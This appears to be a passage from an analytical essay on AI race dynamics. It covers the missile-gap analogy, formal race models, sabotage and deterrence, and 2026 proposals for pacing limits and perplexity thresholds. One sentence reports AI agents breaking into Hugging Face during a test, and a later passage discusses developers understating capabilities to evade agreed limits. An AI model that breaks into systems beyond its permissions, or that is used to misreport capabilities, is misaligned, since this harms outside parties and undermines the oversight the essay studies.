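The Soviet Union had 91 launchers in mid-1963, so the last main forecast was right. The Air Force had access to the same photographs, but its forecast was still almost three times the actual number. With good observation, most of the intelligence community corrected its estimates much faster than the Air Force, which had an interest in large numbers.

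The false belief had already helped speed up the arms race, and correcting it didn't stop the race. By 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers and 656 more launchers on submarines, according to McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* (1967). Senior officials had known since about March 1961 that there was no missile gap, so the mistake can't explain all of these launchers. Tim Naftali, another historian on the JFK Library panel, attributes much of the excess to politics and to fear of a later Soviet surge. Historians disagree about whether the American build-up provoked the Soviet one that followed.

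Khrushchev's son once asked him why he exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles. He answered that the number mattered less than whether "Americans believed in our power". Naftali thinks the bluff backfired because it encouraged the Americans to build more. An AI company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could likewise lead competitors to buy more chips or take fewer precautions to close a lead that doesn't exist.

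### Evidence that is harder to fake

One objection is that serious rivals don't rely on rumour. A competing developer can run a released model on its own private tests, interview people who have worked on it, and read share-sale documents, in which false statements may lead to lawsuits or prosecution. Intelligence services look for independent sources, like the second spy who supplied the plutonium bomb design. By November 2026, METR's report and Anthropic's filing were public, so nobody had to guess from posts on X whether the company's research was speeding up.

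Professional scepticism protects people from bad evidence, but the missile gap shows that they can still lack the evidence they need. In early 1960, the CIA had the equivalent of only ten to twelve full-time analysts trying to locate Soviet missiles, and they couldn't go through everything the government had already collected. Their chief, Roland Inlow, doubted that two or three times as many analysts would have made much faster progress, because the evidence they needed didn't exist yet.

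Evidence about AI is also easier to withhold than evidence about missile launch sites. Satellites could count Soviet launchers without Soviet permission, but METR needed Anthropic's permission. If a company refuses to admit evaluators and doesn't sell shares to the public, rivals may have to rely on weaker sources. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that governments can't be sure what AI their adversaries have built or stolen, or even whether to trust their own intelligence agencies. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected in American infrastructure for years until 2023. He proposes a verification system in which each side proves specific facts about its AI while keeping the technical details private.

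AI-made forgeries weaken leaked documents, which are some of the better evidence. A language model can write hundreds of pages of consistent internal messages in an afternoon. Suppose this raised the share of false claims backed by convincing records from 0.1% to 5%. A leak that would have made readers 89% sure a claim was true would then make them 14% sure. A company could also dismiss genuine documents as AI-made, and many people would believe it.

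A crude fake can spread widely before anyone exposes it. On 18 June 2024, a viral post on X appeared to show a Russian propaganda account displaying an error message because it had run out of credits for an OpenAI model. OpenAI reported in *Hoax* (2024), published that October, that its models could not have produced the message. It could check this because the fake was about its own systems. If somebody forged evidence of a secret intelligence explosion, the company best able to disprove it would be the one people suspected of lying.

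Other evidence is hard to forge with any tool. A rival that obtains model weights can run them to see what the model can do. If a leaker posts a correct proof of a famous open problem, readers can check it, and a forger would need a model about as good as the one the leak describes to produce such a proof. These tests work better for a model's abilities than for the speed of the research behind it, since logs and productivity figures are only text and so are easier to forge. AI also helps people check reports, so true ones should get lost among false ones less often.

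### Who stays ignorant, and for how long

The public is the easiest to keep ignorant. Most people can't test a model, have little initial suspicion that an explosion is under way, and have already heard the singularity announced. Almost ten months passed before OpenAI's release showed which parts of the Q\* story were true, and an explosion that lasted less than a year could be over before most people believed in it. Governments without their own access to the companies' data might not do much better. Belief in the missile gap lasted almost four years, and the correction came 13 months after the first satellite film.

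The closest competitors are much harder to fool about whether something is happening. False reports might delay their response by days or weeks. By the copying-lag formula, two extra weeks would increase the front-runner's advantage by about 3% if its capability doubled every year, and by about 40% if it doubled every month. False alarms can also shorten the front-runner's lead, because a competitor that believes a premature rumour may start trying to catch up before the front-runner has pulled ahead.

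Mistaken beliefs about methods could last longer. A competitor might reject a good training technique because of one bad experiment, and no photograph or benchmark score would reveal the mistake. The German mistake about carbon lasted for the rest of the war.

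## What rivals do once they know

The second step of the argument is that rivals who find out about an intelligence explosion can either match the front-runner or stop it. Matching the front-runner only adds to the progress, so the argument works only if rivals are able and willing to stop it. They could do that through sabotage or an agreement for everyone to slow down, but they might just race harder instead.

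### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's level of safety, whatever precautions the other teams took.

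A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. With an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more ability counts compared with skipping precautions. When µ is small, a weak team can overtake a much more capable one by taking fewer precautions.

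Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose, and that level depends on what the teams know. If they know nothing about capabilities, even their own, they all choose the same level, µ/(*en*) for *n* teams, or full safety if that comes to more than 1. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams choose less safety because they are probably behind, while strong teams can be more careful.

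If every developer knows the others' capabilities, the runner-up limits how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the runner-up's enmity toward the leader. The runner-up holds back only if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, so *s* can be at most Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader takes a fifth of full precautions and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a gap of 1 or more, it can take every precaution.

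For two teams with an enmity of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When µ is 2, for example, teams that know neither capability take every precaution. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is one in three, and if each knows both, it is five in twelve. The gap between the last two columns is wider when µ is 4. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak, and this quickly becomes rarer as µ rises. Teams that know both capabilities take big risks whenever the two are close, whether both teams are weak or both are strong.

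AI companies know a good deal about their own models, so the columns relevant to leaks and spying are the last two. The difference between them depends on enmity (*e*). If *e* is 0.5 and µ is 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they also know each other's, so openness makes the race safer at these values. The chance of disaster also depends on the number of teams. With full information, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 42% to 67%.

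In the same calculation, when µ is 2, the winner is faster if rivals know each other's capabilities, which is the opposite of what the second step requires. A team's score represents how fast it progresses, though it doesn't give a date. The most capable team wins in all three cases, so any safety it gives up adds directly to the winning score. That score averages 0.33 if the teams know nothing, 0.67 if each knows only its own capability and 0.75 if each knows both teams' capabilities.

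In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can respond to information only by changing their precautions. They can't attack one another or sign a treaty, so the model can't show how often informed rivals would do either. The researchers do suggest that teams could reduce the danger by building trust, merging or agreeing on common aims, and that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach.

### When the best team can lose

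Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, changed one assumption and got a different answer. In the earlier model, the team with the highest score always wins. They allowed for luck by making the chance of winning

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where the lead is one team's score minus the other's. The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A team that leads by 0.2 wins 98% of the time if *m* is 20, 77% of the time if it is 6 and 55% of the time if it is 1. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

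Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. If rivals learn that they are far apart, they compete less, because the one behind sees little point in cutting precautions and the one ahead can be careful without much risk of losing. If they learn that they are close, they compete harder, since a small cut in precautions could decide the race. In the comparison that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, disclosure made the race more dangerous when *m* was above 6 and safer when it was below.

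Luck affects safety choices most when rivals know they are evenly matched. A tiny cut in safety greatly improves each one's chances if the better score always wins, but it barely helps if the result is partly luck, so even a little luck makes them more careful. Rivals who know only their own capability expect a larger gap on average, so a little luck changes their choices less.

Whether developers race when they can see each other's progress depends partly on how predictable AI research is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect leads to be decisive when a technology is a new version of something that already works, and less decisive when nobody knows which approach will succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their research. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and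 the United States was preparing to spend enormous sums.

Much of today's AI progress looks more like 1942. Developers improve designs that already work, and they can often forecast the gains from more computing power. That suggests a fairly high *m*, at which close competitors would respond to disclosure by cutting corners. But automated research might also produce a surprising new method, and a developer that was behind could then win by finding it first.

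The historical examples in the paper fit both effects. The United States knew about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower was in no hurry. After Sputnik went up in October 1957, the Americans launched their own satellite within four months. South Africa, which hid its nuclear programme, built six weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but stayed out of the race because they could see they were far behind.

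These cases illustrate the model but are weaker as tests of it, because they have other possible explanations. Argentina and Brazil, for instance, also faced international pressure. Rivals also sometimes misjudge the gap. During the missile gap scare, the Americans built faster because they feared a Soviet lead that did not exist.

In a further version of the model, the loser can also cause a disaster. Each team then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If the teams know nothing, have an enmity of 1 and share responsibility for safety equally, each takes half the precautions it would take if only the winner's mattered, unless the limit of full safety applies. This version may suit AI better, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the company had won the race.

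### Openness that narrows the gap

Both models treat capabilities as fixed and describe what happens when rivals learn about them. But a leak of methods also changes the capabilities. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could make the competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer with a year's lead could spend six months making its system safe and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind if it did the same work.

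Dividing the gap (Δ) by enmity (*e*) gives a rough estimate of the leader's level of safety. If enmity is 1 and a leak of methods narrows the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, safety falls from 80% to 20%. News of a competitor's test score would leave the gap at 0.8. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and developers' goals was more clearly beneficial, so his argument doesn't support hiding everything.

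There is also some direct evidence that hearing about a rival's work makes AI companies race. OpenAI started its costly effort on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing rumours about Anthropic, and nothing suggests that it considered stopping Anthropic. A mathematical prize matters much less than an intelligence explosion, and nobody had a safety reason to stop that work. Still, companies have few lawful ways to stop a competitor. Sabotage and binding limits are mostly options for governments.

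### When racing provokes an attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that governments would have a strong motive for sabotage. They were responding to people who wanted the United States to race China to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. The case for racing assumes that the first state to have superintelligence could defeat any other, even a nuclear power, and that states know this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument.

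A rival that believed all this would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones. A full nuclear war would be as bad for it as losing the race, but it might judge that a limited attack would not escalate into one. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

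They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such a war.

- Its rivals don't understand the stakes. But then they aren't racing to superintelligence, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- Its rivals can't tell how far the project has got. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely, because a rival could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
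- Its rivals think they can win. But then the race must be close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

Armstrong and colleagues find that in the last case, fully informed teams take the fewest precautions. A gap small enough to discourage sabotage may therefore also encourage recklessness.

If rivals can steal research or model weights, they can keep up, and the United States gains little from its project. Better security could prevent the theft, but it would give rivals more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that concentrating the work in a few secure sites would make the project easier to destroy.

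Katzke and Futerman's argument is the best support in the literature for the claim that informed rivals would stop an explosion, but it has a weak point. They say that superintelligence gives one state a decisive advantage only if capabilities rise very suddenly, because otherwise others would keep pace. Yet they also expect rivals to see the danger in time to act. A rival could see a giant data centre years before the advantage became decisive, but a sudden rise in its models' capabilities might come only weeks before. The rival would then have to attack early, with only the data centre as evidence, or risk being too late.

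An early attack on a superintelligence project would also hit commercial AI services. In 2026 the American companies closest to building superintelligence also sell AI to businesses and the public, and they can use the same chips for customers and for research. Katzke and Futerman, however, expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI.

### Deterrence and what rivals can observe

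*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a strategy based on the threat of sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if those fail, bomb data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the leading AI powers were already in this position.

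Sabotage has an advantage over copying because a state can prepare it beforehand, for example by hiding in another country's networks as the Volt Typhoon hackers did. If a rival could attack within a week of deciding to, it would have five weeks to notice a six-week explosion, even if it needed months to match one. In the notation of the first section, R could be very short, so whether the rival can act in time depends almost entirely on D, the time it takes to find out.

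D is hard to shorten when progress comes from software, because satellites and power monitoring can't detect a better training method. Even a foreign intelligence agency with access to a company's internal records might not notice an acceleration quickly, since Anthropic was late to notice one of its own.

An attacker also risks acting on a false alarm. As with leaks, most warnings may be false if real bids for superintelligence are rare. A state that attacked on every warning would then usually start a conflict over a bid that didn't exist, but if it waited for better evidence, it might act too late.

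Deterrence might work even if states aren't sure they would be caught. If an American government thought there was a one in four chance that China would detect a bid for power and destroy the data centres, that might be enough to deter it. This argument is reasonable for a government that decides once, in advance, whether to start a project, but less so when companies drift into an intelligence explosion through many small improvements, none of which looks like such a bid.

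Even a successful attack might only cause a delay. A developer can keep copies of its weights in several places, and a state that had lost one data centre would probably protect the next one better. If several developers were advancing together, the attacker would have to stop all of them, including any in its own country, to end the explosion altogether. Deterrence is therefore more useful against a local explosion in another country than against a shared one.

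### How much trust an agreement needs

Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence. They think the states are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, but race if the other races. In their example, the outcome is worth 10 to a state if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races.

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to it and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. With those payoffs, even poor verification would be enough to make holding back the better choice.

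The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value is 9 instead of 2, a state needs to be more than 50% sure the other won't race before it will hold back. At 9.9 it needs to be 91% sure, and above 10 it will race even if it trusts the other completely. Katzke and Futerman put the value low because they expect a lone racer to risk war, losing control of its AI, and giving a few people enough power to end democracy at home. President Trump seems to disagree. In September 2026 he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there probably wouldn't be a second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

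Fear of a rival can lead a state to build superintelligence even when it takes the danger seriously. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it thinks both outcomes are equally bad, it goes ahead. An agreement would have to bring the chance of China building it below 10%, and a promise from Beijing might not do that without a way to verify it.

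Inspectors must see enough to know whether a state is complying without learning its other secrets, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem is the main reason arms control is rare. Inspection is easiest when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and isn't already spread through the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, since it needs huge data centres and nobody uses superintelligence yet. They suggest keeping such training sites separate from military computing.

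### Amodei's call to slow down

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 show what developers thought others should be able to check. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. He worried that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also worried that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage, and he thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

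Amodei proposed three steps and did not ask anybody to stop training models. First, each leading company would permanently give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, as some bank supervisors have. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though he noted that some of this would need government help to be legal. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported that this could include a limit on how fast AI improves itself.

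Sam Altman agreed with Amodei that companies should slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. They had all watched the same acceleration, and at least in public they responded by supporting limits, contrary to what one might expect from the race models.

The governments were less keen. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, as The Indian Express noted in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

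The US government was best placed to stop an American intelligence explosion, but it knew about the acceleration and declined to stop it. On 29 September it published an accord with the heads or senior executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method. The reported terms don't limit how fast a company may improve its models.

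In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and asked for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. Anthropic had begun working with its embedded evaluators by then. But thezvi complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies weren't giving evaluators the full access of an employee, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman described the same problem on a larger scale.

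It is also unclear how far the call binds Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi noticed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. That may be ordinary legal caution, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down would still want a firmer commitment.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

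On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers track the perplexity of their base models, which have been through only the first main stage of training. He gave figures for log-perplexity, the average surprise at each new token, where lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

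| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| below 0.8 | Sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.7 | Further "transformative" abilities that OpenAI expects |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain score until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), one condition for passing it could be a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he named neither the first limit nor a starting date.

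He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. This is an unusual case of a leading developer revealing its capabilities to make an agreement possible. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that companies usually guard such data as trade secrets. The published scores reveal much less about OpenAI's methods than about its capabilities. They include a score for an internal model better than GPT-6.2, so competitors learned that OpenAI's internal models had moved further ahead of its released ones.

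It is too early to tell whether this will calm the race or speed it up. Microsoft responded within days by publishing a score of 0.819 for its own base model, roughly level with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called for more coordination. That fits the hopeful case in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where a developer competes less when it can see it is behind. But a public statement is easy to make, and Microsoft has not promised to slow down. A developer that scored 0.75 might also respond differently.

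### What rivals could check

Microsoft could make the comparison because it had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Most rivals have neither. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a developer that uses them gets a worse score per token. Measuring the score per byte of text would fix this. For example, a score of 0.8 per token at four bytes per token and a score of 0.6 per token at three bytes per token both equal 0.2 per byte.

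The test data are a bigger problem. OpenAI measures its models on parts of its internal code that it has kept out of their training. Sharing this code with every competitor would give away some of OpenAI's work, and competitors could then train on the test. A neutral body could hold a secret test set, but each developer would have to let it test the real model.

An agreed limit would also give developers close to it a reason to understate their models' abilities, though they usually want to overstate them. A developer could submit an older version for testing or not mention the new one. A rival who saw only the published score couldn't detect this, but an embedded evaluator might, given access to the records of every large training run and enough freedom to look for unlisted runs.

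Even an honestly reported perplexity score can miss major advances. thezvi pointed out that, by OpenAI's figures, base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In that time the company introduced reasoning models, which owe much of their strength to training done after the base model is built. A limit on perplexity would have barely affected this advance, one of the biggest of the period. Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve in OpenAI's figures is partly an artefact of how the company measured it.

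A limit on computing power would be much easier for outsiders to check, since chips and power stations are hard to hide. But a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, argued that perplexity is a better measure than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of the same computing power. So the limit that rivals can most easily verify is one that an intelligence explosion could get around, while more effective limits depend on people inside the company.

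A speed limit on self-improvement would be the most direct restraint and perhaps the hardest to check. METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic. If capability doubles every 5.5 months, a model can become about 1.4 times as capable in that time. If it doubles every month, the model can become nearly six times as capable, and the assessment would be badly out of date when it was published. Evaluators who worked at the company permanently could keep up better, but they would need AI to help them and would have to decide how far to trust it.

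All of this assumes that a developer lets the evaluators in. The six companies that IANS lists as signing the White House accord are American. China and the United States have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would help after an incident, but it wouldn't let either country check how fast the other's models were improving.
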